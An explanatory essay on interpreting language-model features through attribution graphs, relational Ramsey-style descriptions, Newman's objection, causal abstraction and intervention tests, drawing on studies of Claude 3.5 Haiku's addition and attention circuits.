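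On unusual text, error nodes can hide all the relevant computation. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware written with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the features behind the refusal to any token.

*Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) avoids error nodes by searching for a circuit in the original model, with whole attention heads and MLPs as the nodes. On average, 1.3% of the connections recovered about 60% of the model's performance on a multiple-choice exam question. But an MLP node combines thousands of functions, so these circuits show where information flows without describing any particular feature.

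Even a graph with few errors is too large to read, since a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Researchers therefore remove the least influential nodes. For one prompt about an acronym, the default setting reduced the graph from 236 nodes to 55 and its completeness from 0.87 to 0.70, counting removed nodes as errors. For larger models, computer memory limits the graph even before this pruning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) traces back from only the 7,500 most influential features. A description written from a pruned graph therefore leaves out the nodes researchers removed as well as anything the transcoder missed.

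### A feature for 6 + 9

Addition is a good test because researchers can check a feature on every problem of a given size. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=", which it completes with "95", and manually grouped the features in the graph by role.

The graph contains several parallel paths. On one path, features at "36" and "59" pick out the final digits and feed a feature at "=" that responds to a 6 and a 9. This feature feeds others for sums that end in 5. Other paths carry the rough size of the two numbers and arrive at a sum near 92. The paths combine near the end of the network and raise the logit for "95", the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

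Without its name, the feature for 6 and 9 is X in this description:

There are features U, V, X and Y such that U is active on "36", V is active on "59", U and V both raise X at "=", X raises Y, and X and Y both raise the logits for numbers that end in 5 relative to other numbers.

A single graph is evidence only about the tokens it contains, so we can't tell from it whether U responds to any number ending in 6, to numbers in the thirties, or to 36 alone. The researchers settled such questions by plotting each feature's activation on all 10,000 of their addition problems in a grid, with one number on each axis. The grids show that, on these problems, U is active on numbers ending in 6 and V on numbers ending in 9.

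Ameisen and colleagues admit that they made many mistakes when they labeled these features from text examples alone. For example, they labeled X, which responds to 6 + 9, as a feature for any sum ending in 5, because a 5 comes next in both cases. X receives its input from the digits 6 and 9, while Y, which does respond to sums ending in 5, also receives input from a feature for 7 + 8. A description that includes both inputs and outputs therefore distinguishes X from Y.

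However, the correction required an exhaustive test, which is possible for few subjects. The researchers also had trouble telling whether a feature responded to only a few inputs or just seemed to because those inputs were common in their texts. They expect labels to be much less reliable for subjects like refusals, where features may differ only slightly and nobody can list every case.

Arithmetic also explains why a step like X has to exist. Suppose a feature at "=" read the two numbers directly, with attention held fixed. Its input would then be a sum f(x) + g(y), with one term for each number. For any such sum,

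[f(1) + g(4)] + [f(2) + g(3)] = [f(1) + g(3)] + [f(2) + g(4)]

A feature for "the sum is 5" that adds a contribution from each digit should fire on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so both totals must exceed its threshold. The totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four contributions, so at least one of them must also exceed the threshold, and the feature wrongly fires on that pair. A feature for one pair of digits avoids this problem because its threshold can be too high for either digit to reach alone. A later feature can then add up the outputs of the features for pairs that give the same final digit.

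This argument applies to any network that thresholds a sum of its inputs, but it does not prove that the original model works through separate pairs of digits. Lindsey and colleagues cite other research in which models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. They suspect that transcoders "shatter" such shapes into many separate features because training rewards preserving information, not geometry. Interventions on the groups of features in the graph mostly had the predicted effects, but a model that used a helix might respond similarly. The description of X is accurate for the replacement model, but it may describe a fragment of a smoother structure in the original.

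Grouping and describing nodes by hand is slow. *ADAG* (2026) automates both steps with a method close to a relational description. It separately describes the parts of the input that drive each group of nodes and what the group contributes to the output, then summarizes the two descriptions. The summary reintroduces a name for the group, but readers can still check it against the two descriptions.

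### Why attention went where it did

Because the graph holds attention fixed, it shows what information moved between positions but not why it moved, which is sometimes the most interesting part. Ameisen and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku continue "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" and traced the answer, "Sally". The graph linked the logit for "Sally" to the earlier token "Sally", both directly and through features that promote the name. These links are correct, but they omit why an induction head attends to the earlier "Sally", which is that it came after "Aunt", the same token as the current one.

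A token can also look unimportant because it acts through attention. In the graph for "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", the word "National" has almost no influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that its main role is to direct attention to other words.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extend the graphs to cover this. A head's score for attending from position i to position j is x_i W_QK x_jᵀ, before the softmax. If the residual stream at each position is written as a sum of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

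score_ij = Σ_s Σ_t z_s z_t (dec_s W_QK dec_tᵀ) + terms for biases and errors

Here s indexes the features at the attending position and t indexes those at the attended position. With 100 active features at each position, a single head has 10,000 pairs, which the researchers rank by size.

They also need to know which heads carried each edge. Two transcoder features may be many layers apart, and the number of routes through heads between them grows exponentially with that distance. Kamath and colleagues therefore use sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge spans one layer and passes through at most one head. But this method no longer replaces the MLPs with transcoders, so an edge through an MLP is again only a local approximation that may not hold on other prompts.

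With this method, the missing part of the "Aunt Sally" chain can be written down:

A head G carries information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally", which raises a feature K at "Sally". A feature Q is active on the second "Aunt". Together, Q and K raise the score of another head, H, for attending from the second "Aunt" to "Sally", and H raises the logit for "Sally".

The clause about Q and K describes a new kind of link, from a pair of features to an attention score instead of from one feature to another. The mechanism is also more complicated than in small models, where the first head simply attends to the previous position. In Haiku, the score for G came mostly from features for first names at "Sally" paired with features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." at the token before. Kamath and colleagues left out the effect of position, which probably also matters, because "Sally" should attend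 to the nearest title when the text mentions several aunts.

In another case, the only clear difference between two chains was which heads carried the information. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both graphs, the deciding features received strong input from fairly general features at "banana". But one group of heads attends to "banana" when the color fits the fruit, and another when it doesn't. A relational description that omitted the heads would give much the same chain for opposite answers.

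The new links also have limits. An attention score means little without the scores of the competing positions, and Kamath and colleagues still have to look for important competitors by hand. Error nodes also remain a problem. On a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, they found that heads attend to the right option because features for a correct answer are active there. But they could not trace how the model had recognized 1945 as correct, because error nodes obscured the inputs coming from the other tokens.

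Others replace the attention layers with simpler parts, as transcoders do for MLPs. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) introduces Lorsa, which has many more heads than the original layer but activates only a few of them at each token. Each head writes along a single direction, so it can be a node in a graph, like a feature. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University has combined Lorsa with transcoders, and Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lets anyone generate the resulting graphs for Qwen3-1.7B. It also lists the pairs of features that contributed most to the attention for each Lorsa node.

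*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead changes the model, training it further so that each token attends to fewer others. Over ten graphs, explaining 90% of the edge strength took 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions than in ordinary GPT-2. However, the original model may work differently from the retrained one.

A head can also play different roles on different prompts, so what one graph shows about it may not generalize. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) built *HeadVis*, an interactive tool, to give researchers an overview of individual heads across many texts, like the one they already have for features. Fixed attention remains common. Draye and colleagues use it in their 2026 library and list attention as an important next step.

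### Features that matter by being inactive

The graphs include only active features, which keeps them small but leaves out features whose suppression affected the output. Ameisen and colleagues found an example while studying why models make things up. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that promote declining to answer, and features for familiar people and for questions with known answers suppress them. If a feature that promotes declining receives an input of 3 from the form of a question and −4 from features for Michael Jordan, its total input is −1. It is therefore inactive and does not appear in the graph, even though its inactivity is part of the reason the model answers.

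A relational description can cover such a case with a clause like "Z would be active if X were not, and Z would lower the logit for 'basketball'". But Z is hard to find among tens of millions of inactive features. Ameisen and colleagues compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and looked at features active in at least one of the two. This works if the researcher can guess which comparison will reveal the hidden feature. They also suggest searching for features that would become active if one other feature were removed, which would need no guess but would require many interventions on every prompt.

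## Checking that the description fits only one feature

A relational description can be right about every link and still fit several features. In that case nobody can tell which one it describes.

### A toy network with a tie

Suppose that token A feeds two features, F1 and F2, each with a weight of 1. Both feed a third feature, F3, also with a weight of 1, and F3 raises the logit for token x. Without names, the description is:

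There are three different features X, Y and Z such that A feeds X and Y with weight 1, X and Y feed Z with weight 1, and Z raises the logit for x.

Every clause is true whether (X, Y, Z) is (F1, F2, F3) or (F2, F1, F3). Lewis's rule requires exactly one sequence of features to fit the whole description, so, strictly applied, it implies that none of the three variables names a feature. That seems too harsh for Z, which is F3 either way. A more practical rule is that a variable names a feature if it stands for that feature in every sequence that fits.

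Now suppose that F1 also lowers the logit for y and F2 does not. If we add the clause "X lowers the logit for y", only (F1, F2, F3) fits. The clause also identifies F2, even though it doesn't mention Y, because F2 is the only candidate left for Y. This depends on the word "different", without which F1 could be both X and Y.

In general, a description fails to single out a feature if you can swap that feature for another without changing any stated relation. The swap may involve several features at once, but the tokens and logits must stay fixed, because we can already tell "cave" from "cricket". For example, if a model has one chain from "cave" through X to "flew" and another from "cricket" through Y to "swung", the chains have the same shape, and only their endpoints distinguish X from Y.

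Most descriptions state only a few of a feature's links, so features that differ in their other links can fit the same description. "A feeds X" fits every feature that A feeds. If two features were alike in all their relations, little would be lost by describing them as a pair. The ambiguity matters when they differ in a relation that the description omits. For example, someone who suppressed F2 in the toy network, expecting the logit for y to rise, would see no change.

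A difference in raw weights does not always distinguish two features. Suppose F2 read A with a weight of 2, had twice the threshold of F1, and fed F3 with a weight of 0.5. It would be twice as active as F1 but have the same effect on F3 for every input. The weights differ only because F2's activity is on a different scale in the dictionary. Comparing the products of the weights along each path (1 × 1 for F1 and 2 × 0.5 for F2) avoids mistaking this difference in scale for a difference in effect.

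### Newman's objection

An argument by the mathematician Max Newman suggests that the problem could go far beyond a few ties. In 1927, the philosopher Bertrand Russell held that we know only the structure of the world behind our perceptions. In his view, we know that some relation arranges the unobserved things in a certain pattern, but we don't know which relation. Newman replied in 1928 that this is almost no knowledge at all.

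Suppose a theory claims that some relation arranges four unobservable things in a line. Take any four such things a, b, c and d, and let R hold between a and b, b and c, and c and d, and no other pairs. In standard logic any list of pairs counts as a relation, so R exists, and the claim is true whatever the four things are like. It would be false only if there were fewer than four such things. But Newman pointed out that whether matter consists of atoms is a real question that people have to settle by evidence. Russell admitted in a letter that Newman had shown his statements to be "either false or trivial".

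In *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*, Demopoulos and Friedman revived the objection and applied it to Ramsey sentences. They argued that if a theory is consistent and all its observational consequences are true, the truth of its Ramsey sentence follows from mathematics alone, provided the world contains the right number of things.

To see what this would mean for features, replace the links in the Michael Jordan example with variables too:

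There are features X and Y and relations R, S and T such that "Jordan" bears R to X, X bears S to Y, and Y bears T to the logit for "basketball".

Suppose we pick two unrelated features, such as one for semicolons and one for British spellings. We define R to hold between "Jordan" and the semicolon feature, S between the two features, and T between the British spelling feature and the logit for "basketball". The description is then true of these two features, and we could make it true of any other pair in the model in the same way.

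Ketland, in *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification*, proved exactly how much content is left. He divides things into observable and unobservable ones, and uses variables for every relation that involves an unobservable thing. His theorem is:

The Ramsey sentence of a theory is true if and only if the theory has a full model that is empirically correct and contains the right number of unobservable things.

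Here a "model" is a collection of things and relations that makes the theory true. It is full if the variables can stand for any relation, and empirically correct if its observable part has the same structure as the observable part of the real world.

If the Ramsey sentence is true, the real things and the relations whose existence it asserts already form such a model. For the other direction, we start with a model that meets both conditions. We pair its observable things with the real ones so that the observable relations match, and pair its unobservable things with the real ones in any way. We then let real things stand in a relation whenever their partners in the model do. The theory is true of the real things under these relations, so the Ramsey sentence is true. Because any pairing of the unobservable things works, the proof depends only on how many of them there are.

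Ketland also corrects a detail in Demopoulos and Friedman's claim by showing that a theory can have only true observational consequences and still lack an empirically correct model. In his example, the observable things are numbers, and a certain theory of truth implies that some number has a property, but also that 0 lacks it, 1 lacks it, and so on for every number. Any model of the theory must therefore contain extra "numbers", although everything the theory implies about arithmetic alone is true. Ketland suggests that a real case would depend on whether there are infinitely many observable things. A language model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum text length has finitely many inputs, so the correction probably matters little here.

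### Philosophers' replies

In *Ramseyfication and structural realism*, Zahar (2004) argues that Russell's trouble comes from leaving observation terms out of the final description. His example is a theory on which all F are T and all T are K, where F and K are observable and T is theoretical. Its Ramsey sentence is "There is a property X such that all F are X and all X are K". This is equivalent to "All F are K", since if all F are K, we can let X be F. A single F that is not K would refute it, and no list of observed cases proves it, so it is not a mathematical truth.

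The reply answers the charge of triviality, but such a description may still reveal little about anything unobservable. One example is "There is an X that is active on every text about Michael Jordan's sport, and whenever X is active, the logit for 'basketball' is higher than the one for 'football'." If X can be any property of a text, this is equivalent to a statement about the model's outputs on those texts. Endpoints make a description testable, but something more is needed for it to describe the inside of the model.

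One candidate is to allow only real relations, which would exclude mere lists of pairs. Newman anticipated this proposal and gave a counterexample. Suppose the required pattern connects one thing to three others that have no connections among themselves. If we label the one thing with a Latin letter and the others with Greek letters, "has a label from a different alphabet" is a real relation that produces exactly that pattern. We could exclude such cases by demanding an important relation, but Newman thought it absurd to treat importance as a basic quality of the world that nobody can analyze. Carnap, facing a similar problem in his own system, did something close to this when he proposed to count the idea of a "natural" relation, one that people can experience, as a basic concept of logic. Demopoulos and Friedman side with Newman.

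Causal relations are more promising. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, argues that the vocabulary we understand in advance has to include words for physical links, such as "causes" or "physically necessitates", because unintended interpretations are inevitable without them. He also limits the candidates for a theoretical term to natural properties and kinds. The two restrictions may be hard to separate. Yudell (2010), in *Melia and Saatsi on structural realism*, examines a proposal to add phrases such as "it is physically necessary that" without limiting which properties and relations count, and argues that the proposal effectively needs that limit too.

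*Relational Observables, Quiddities, and Structural Realism* (2025) instead defines observations themselves by their place in a network of possible and necessary connections. According to the paper, Newman's objection in its standard form then can't arise, because there are no independent observations to which the network could reduce. This reply doesn't suit language models, since anyone can identify a token without knowing anything about its place in such a network.

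Other philosophers question whether Newman's objection properly targets structural realism, the view that we should believe what science tells us about the structure of the unobservable world. Cruse (2005), in *Ramsey sentences, structural realism and trivial realization*, argues that the best version of this view differs from belief in Ramsey sentences, and that neither position needs the premises that make it collapse. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes two readings of Russell. On the first, variables replace all the nonlogical terms, including observational ones, and we know only how many things there are. On the second, knowing a structure means knowing how things are related, just not which things they are. Lutz considers that knowledge far from trivial, and on this reading Newman's objection merely restates structural realism.

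Lutz's second reading suits nameless features well. A researcher who knew the whole pattern of links would know a great deal about a model, even without knowing which vectors fill which places. Smithson (2017) reports, in *Newman's Objection and the No Miracles Argument*, the complaint that replies to Newman "give up the spirit" of structural realism. Someone describing features doesn't have to defend structural realism and can use whatever else is known about the model.

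### Links that researchers can measure

In his letter, Russell added that he had never really meant that we know only structure. He had assumed that a relation we can perceive among our perceptions also connects them to unperceived events. Pashby (2015), in *Understanding Russell's Response to Newman*, argues that this let Russell answer Newman's objection, because a relation we perceive is not unknown.

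In a language model, researchers have this kind of access to nearly all the relations they describe. A virtual weight is the dot product of two stored vectors, and "suppressing X lowers Y" reports an experiment. A relational description therefore needs variables only for features:

There are features X and Y such that the virtual weight from X to Y is at least 0.3, and Y raises the logit for "basketball" relative to "football".

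The features for semicolons and British spellings no longer fit the description unless their vectors happen to have the right dot products. The description can be false, and a researcher can check it by searching the dictionary. Newman's original objection fails here because it depends on being free to choose the relations.

Fixed relations still leave room for accidental matches. Suppose a dictionary has N features, and each link in a description holds by chance for a fraction p of the candidates. If the links are independent, a description with m unnamed features and k links fits about

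N^m × p^k

sequences of features by accident. With 10 million features and a chance of one in 1,000 per link, this gives:

| Description | Unnamed features | Links | Accidental matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token → X → logit | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| The same, with one more link to a token | 1 | 3 | 0.01 |
| Token → X → Y → logit | 2 | 3 | 100,000 |
| The same, with three more links to tokens or logits | 2 | 6 | 0.0001 |

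Lengthening a bare chain makes the problem worse, because each new feature adds 10 million candidates and only one link to exclude them. On these assumptions, a description needs about three links per unnamed feature. Features that respond to "cave" probably resemble one another in other ways too, so real links are not independent and the number of rivals could be much higher. The calculation still shows that links to known tokens are valuable, because they exclude candidates without adding another unknown.

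The check also assumes a fixed list of features, and this assumption is the remaining difficulty. The weights are given, but a feature exists as a separate item only because a dictionary picked it out. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* requires an explanation to cite entities that are real, as far as anyone knows, but concedes that there is no clear test for whether a feature is real. If researchers could count any function of a model's activity as a feature, they would regain the freedom that made Newman's examples easy to construct.

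### When anything can count as a feature

In research on causal abstraction, researchers test whether a network carries out some algorithm. They choose an alignment map, an invertible function that rewrites a layer's activity in new coordinates, and assign some of these coordinates to each variable of the algorithm. Then they run the network on one input, replace the coordinates of one variable with their values from another input, and check whether the output matches the algorithm's prediction. The share of correct predictions is called interchange intervention accuracy. Most researchers allow only linear alignment maps.

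*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map between network and algorithm is unrestricted, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task. The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that every layer keeps different inputs apart, that for each output every layer has some activity that would produce it, and that the algorithm's variables fit into the network in the right order. The assumption that layers keep inputs apart is well supported for language models, since Nikolaou and colleagues proved it for almost all weights.

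The proof resembles Newman's argument. If every input produces different activity in a layer, a complicated enough map can work like a lookup table. It identifies the input, assigns it whatever value the algorithm requires, and, when that value is overwritten, translates the result back into activity that produces the required output. The algorithm's structure then comes entirely from the map rather than the network.

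Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. In one task, a model reads a text in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and must continue with the recipient's name. If the text introduces Juana and Kristi and ends with "Kristi gave it to", the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm has a variable for the order of the names. With a flexible nonlinear map, the algorithm perfectly matched Pythia language models of all four tested sizes when their weights were still random. Later in training it also matched the two smallest models, though less accurately, even though these models never learned the task. For the largest model, which started to learn the task around training step 3,000, an eight-layer map gave a nearly perfect match at every stage. Linear maps came close only at the end of training, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own.

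Not every map succeeded. On a simpler network that compares pairs of shapes, accuracy for one algorithm stayed near 50% with every kind of map, probably because the maps were too small. More importantly, a map for the name task had low accuracy on names that were not in its training data. The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that a learned map will work on new inputs.

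Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, treat the theorem as a stronger version of an argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who showed that on a loose definition, physical systems carry out computations far too easily. They give an example of how a change of coordinates can produce a variable. Suppose a network has to decide whether two pairs of objects are alike in this sense: both pairs match, or neither does. One part, D1, records whether the first pair matches, and another, D2, records the final answer. No single part records whether the second pair matches. But D1 and D2 agree exactly when it does, so "D1 agrees with D2" can serve as a variable for the second pair:

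| First pair matches (D1) | Second pair matches | Final answer (D2) | D1 agrees with D2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| No | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | No | Yes | No |

Setting this variable by hand requires changing how D2 works, not just its value. Geiger and colleagues still accept that such a network implements the algorithm, because the mapping gives genuine control over the output, but they deny that every true claim of this kind is a good explanation. A good explanation should predict what the system does with new inputs, which is more likely if the system itself uses the variables. They cite research in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how a model would handle new variants of a task, such as a price in another currency.

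A relational description has some protection against this problem because dictionary features have a simple form and are learned without regard to any later description. Sutter and colleagues' maps, by contrast, were trained to make one particular algorithm fit. The protection weakens if a researcher tries many layers, dictionary sizes and sparsity settings and reports the combination in which the expected chain appears. To keep it, researchers have to choose the dictionary before they look for the chain.

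### Several circuits for one behavior

Even with simple features, a behavior may have more than one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on Boolean functions, which turn true and false inputs into a true or false output. The networks were small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found several circuits that reproduced a network's behavior, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also matched the same network, and one algorithm could match different subspaces of it.

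It is unclear how common this is in large models, where nobody can list all the candidates. The results also affect relational descriptions differently from other explanations. Two circuits for the same behavior can both be present in a network, and then descriptions of both are true. The descriptions conflict only if someone claims that one of the circuits is the one that produced the output. A description should therefore begin "there is a chain", and claiming that it is the only one requires searching for others.

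Matching one algorithm to several subspaces is a bigger problem, because it is the same tie as in the toy network, on a larger scale. The description states the algorithm's relations, and different parts of the network can satisfy them. Adding links to particular tokens may break the tie, but only if the researcher measures links that differ between the subspaces.

### Searching for a concept by its shape

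Hänni, writing on the forum LessWrong for a small research team, proposed listing the relations that a known concept should satisfy and then searching a model for features that satisfy them. The post compares this to Ramsey's method. Hänni's search starts from a human concept, whereas a relational description starts from a feature that may have no name, but both use relations to identify a feature.

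The post's main example is a 2022 method by Burns, Ye, Klein and Steinhardt for finding, without labeled examples, whether a model treats a statement as true. The method searches for a score between 0 and 1 such that the scores of a statement and its negation add up to 1 and each is close to 0 or 1. The score it found matched actual truth fairly well.

However, many other properties meet the same conditions, as Farquhar and colleagues proved in 2023. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions fruit. If it does, give the answer "yes" a score of 1 and the answer "no" a score of 0. If it doesn't, do the reverse:

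| Question | Mentions fruit | Score for "yes" | Score for "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a banana yellow? | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| Is a banana blue? | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| Is Paris in France? | No | 0 | 1 |

Every score is 0 or 1, and the scores for a statement and its negation always add up to 1, so they pass the test perfectly, even though two of the three answers that score 1 are false. The relations only connect a statement's score to its negation's score. They don't fix the score of any particular statement, for example by requiring it to be 1.

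Hänni had already warned in the post that convoluted meanings can satisfy almost any set of relations, and had proposed considering only features that the model has learned. That helps only if few learned features satisfy the same relations. Many might in the post's example of utility, or how much a model values an outcome. Utility should average correctly over gambles, so that an even chance of two outcomes is worth the average of the two. But the expected value of any other quantity, such as rainfall, averages in the same way. For the same reason, a relational description should include links to specific tokens where it can, instead of relying on abstract relations among features.

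### Which links belong in the description

Adding links to a description rules out rival features, but any added link could be wrong. Papineau describes the same dilemma for scientific terms. If a definition includes too few of a theory's assumptions, several things fit it, and if it includes too many, nothing does. He mentions genes, since several kinds of stretches of DNA meet the undisputed criteria for being one, and caloric, the fluid once believed to carry heat. When heat turned out not to be a fluid, scientists concluded that caloric did not exist, but they kept the word "electricity" after learning that electricity was not a fluid either.

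His solution is to sort the assumptions into those that definitely belong to the definition, those that perhaps belong, and those that definitely don't. If exactly one thing satisfies the assumptions that definitely belong, and it also satisfies the doubtful ones, then the term refers to that thing whether or not the doubtful ones are part of the definition.

In the toy network, suppose the definite links are that A feeds X and X feeds F3, and the doubtful one is that X lowers the logit for y. F1 and F2 both have the definite links, but only F1 has the doubtful one, so X refers to F1 alone only if the description includes the doubtful link. The researcher should therefore make the link to y a definite part of the description. If there is another doubtful link, from X to the logit for z, and a better measurement shows that F1 lacks it, the researcher should drop that link, because no feature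 would fit a description that included it.

Requiring every link to hold exactly is risky when measurements contain errors. Lewis suggested letting a term refer to whatever satisfies most of the theory's assumptions. Papineau prefers to weight some assumptions more than others and to count something as the referent if its total score is reasonably high. For features, a link that holds on many kinds of text could count for more than one measured on a single prompt. The researcher should report both the best feature's score and the runner-up's, because a score of 0.9 means little if another feature reaches 0.88.

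### Looking for rivals

Researchers can test for uniqueness by calculating the same links for every feature in the dictionary and counting how many features fit the description within measurement error. If several do, comparing their other links shows which clause to add to separate them. If the description includes two or more unnamed features, researchers have to search combinations of features, but they can start from the endpoints and keep only features with the required link to a token or logit. They should also test the description on text they didn't use to write it. For example, Sutter and colleagues' map for the name task looked perfect until it was tested on new names.

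The method might also produce equally convincing descriptions for a model that has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues (2025) obtained features that looked interpretable from randomly initialized transformers. To check for this, the researcher trains a dictionary on a model with the same architecture but random weights, then writes and tests descriptions in the same way. If 40 of 100 descriptions pass for the trained model and 35 of 100 for the random one, passing is weak evidence that a description reflects something the model learned.

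Such a result wouldn't make the descriptions false. A random transformer still puts the embedding of "cave" into its residual stream, so a feature can detect the word there. The link between the feature and the word is real, but training did not create it. The comparison is therefore most useful for chains through the middle layers, where a researcher wants to claim that the model learned a particular series of steps.

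Finally, the researcher can train the dictionary again from a different random start. The new features will have different vectors and a different order, so an index number such as "feature 4,512" will no longer identify the original feature. The researcher can still search with the same relational description, because it mentions only endpoints and links. If exactly one new feature fits, the role probably isn't an accident of training. If several fit, the original feature may have split into parts, or the description may have been too loose. If none fits, the chain may have been a product of the first dictionary. In each case, all the links have to come from the new dictionary, because of Ramsey's warning about mixing stories.

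## Testing a chain by intervention

A description can fit exactly one feature and still be wrong about the model, because its links may come from the dictionary rather than from the model it approximates. A researcher can test the links by changing the first feature in the original model and checking whether the rest of the chain changes as described.

### The procedure

Suppose a description says that X raises Y, Y raises Z, and Z raises the logit for "basketball" relative to "football". On one prompt, X has an activation of 2. Each unit of X adds 0.5 to Y's input, each unit of Y adds 0.8 to Z's input, and each unit of Z adds 0.6 to the logit difference. Y receives another 1.5 from elsewhere and Z another 0.5, and both have a threshold of 1. Before touching the model, the researcher writes down what should happen:

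| | X | Y | Z | Z's contribution to the logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Remove X | 0 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.02 |
| Reverse X | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove X, hold Y at 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

Removing X lowers the logit difference by 0.48. Reversing X changes X by twice as much but lowers the logit difference by 1.5, more than three times as much, because Y and Z both drop below their thresholds. The predictions therefore have to be calculated separately for each intervention.

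The list should also include nodes that are expected to stay the same. In the Michael Jordan example, one path carries information about the athlete and another carries the request for a sport. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features at the start of either path, the logit for "basketball" changed a lot but the features of the other path changed much less, as expected if the paths run in parallel.

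The researcher then changes X and measures every node, because the logit could fall for reasons unrelated to Y or Z. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* similarly counts an explanation as faithful only to the extent that its intermediate activations match the model's at each layer.

The last row of the table is the blocking test. If the logit difference still falls while Y stays at 2.5, X also reaches the output by a route the description omits, and the remaining drop measures that route's effect. The converse test leaves X alone and sets Y to 1.5. Z and the logit difference should then change as much as they did when the researcher removed X.

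The effect on Y is much weaker evidence than it looks. If attention stays fixed, X affects Y's input through the same fixed weights the researcher used to calculate the link. Ameisen and colleagues point out that an intervention is then almost certain to confirm the link from X to Y. Only the downstream effects, here on Z and the logits, really test the chain.

### Choosing the intervention

Removing a feature means setting its activation to zero, which is normal because most features are inactive most of the time. But removal often has too little effect to change the model's answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore usually reverse features, multiplying their activations by −1, and sometimes use a more negative multiplier. In the acronym prompt that the 18-layer model completes with "DAG", reversing the one feature they had found for continuing with "A" barely affected the output. They saw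 an effect only when they multiplied its activation by −5. They suspect that stronger changes are necessary because their features capture only part of each mechanism. However, a feature never has a negative activation in normal use, so a result at −5 is evidence for the sign of a link but provides little evidence of its size.

Another option is to swap in the feature's value from another prompt. The model does produce that value, although it may never occur together with the rest of the current prompt's activity. Swaps are also noisy, so it helps to average over several prompts.

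Cross-layer features raise a further problem because they write to many layers. If a researcher adds a feature's decoder vectors layer by layer while the model runs, later layers receive their own addition and also respond to the earlier ones, which counts the effect twice. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They calculate in advance what the MLP outputs in a range of layers would be with the changed feature, then hold them at those values so that the change has no knock-on effects through the MLPs within the range. After the range, the model runs normally. Their alternative, iterative patching, recalculates the features inside the range so that they can respond to the change. This captures more of the total effect, but the transcoder has to encode and decode the activity repeatedly, so its errors can build up.

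Researchers also have to decide whether to change one feature or a group. Ameisen and colleagues mostly change groups, because several features often share a role and each contributes only part of it. This suits a claim about the group, but a relational description is usually about one feature, and suppressing six features together does not show whether a particular one mattered. Repeating the test with only the other five suppressed gives some indication of how much that feature adds.

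Any large enough change can disturb a model, so the test needs a control. The control is an equal change to an unrelated feature at the same layer and position, where the size of a change is the length of the vector it adds to the residual stream. Matching activations is not enough, because the scale of a feature's activation is arbitrary. If the control lowers the logit for "basketball" as much as changing X does, the result is not evidence for the chain.

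### The interventions on 36 + 59

The addition circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku gives unusually clear predictions, because one path carries the final digits and another carries the rough size of the sum. Ameisen and colleagues held attention fixed, reversed groups of features on the prompt "calc: 36+59=", and measured the effects on later groups and on the answer.

Reversing the features for numbers ending in 6 suppressed the later features on the digit path, including those for 6 + 9 and for sums ending in 5. The magnitude path stayed mostly intact, and the answer changed from 95 to 98. This confirms that information about the 6 reaches the answer through the digit path, and that the magnitude path can supply the tens digit without it.

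The 8 is harder to interpret. It is the final digit of 9 + 9, as if the model had added the remaining 9 to itself. If so, reversing the features for a final 9 should give 6 + 6 and an answer of 92, but the model answered 91. This result still confirms that the final 9 affects the final digit of the answer, but it does not support the idea that the model doubles whichever digit is left. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such numbers. The relational description predicts only that numbers ending in 5 become less likely relative to other numbers. Both answers are consistent with that prediction, as 93 or 97 would be.

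In the opposite intervention, the researchers reversed the features for the approximate sizes of the two numbers. The magnitude path weakened and the digit path remained. This strengthens the case for two paths, because general damage to the model would probably have weakened both each time.

Two more interventions targeted later steps in the chain. Reversing the features for 6 + 9 spread the model's answers over a range of about five numbers, as expected if the model still computed the approximate sum but not its last digit. Reversing the feature for sums ending in 95 spread the answers over a wider range. To test whether the final 6 acts specifically through the 6 + 9 features, a researcher could reverse the feature for the final 6 while holding the 6 + 9 features at their original values. If it does, the digit path should recover.

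The results above concern one prompt. In a broader check, Ameisen and colleagues removed every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the influence calculated from the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graphs order effects by size fairly well. But the comparison used absolute values, so it did not test whether a feature raised or lowered another. It also included many nearby effects, and predictions get worse many layers after the intervention.

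### Compensation by later layers

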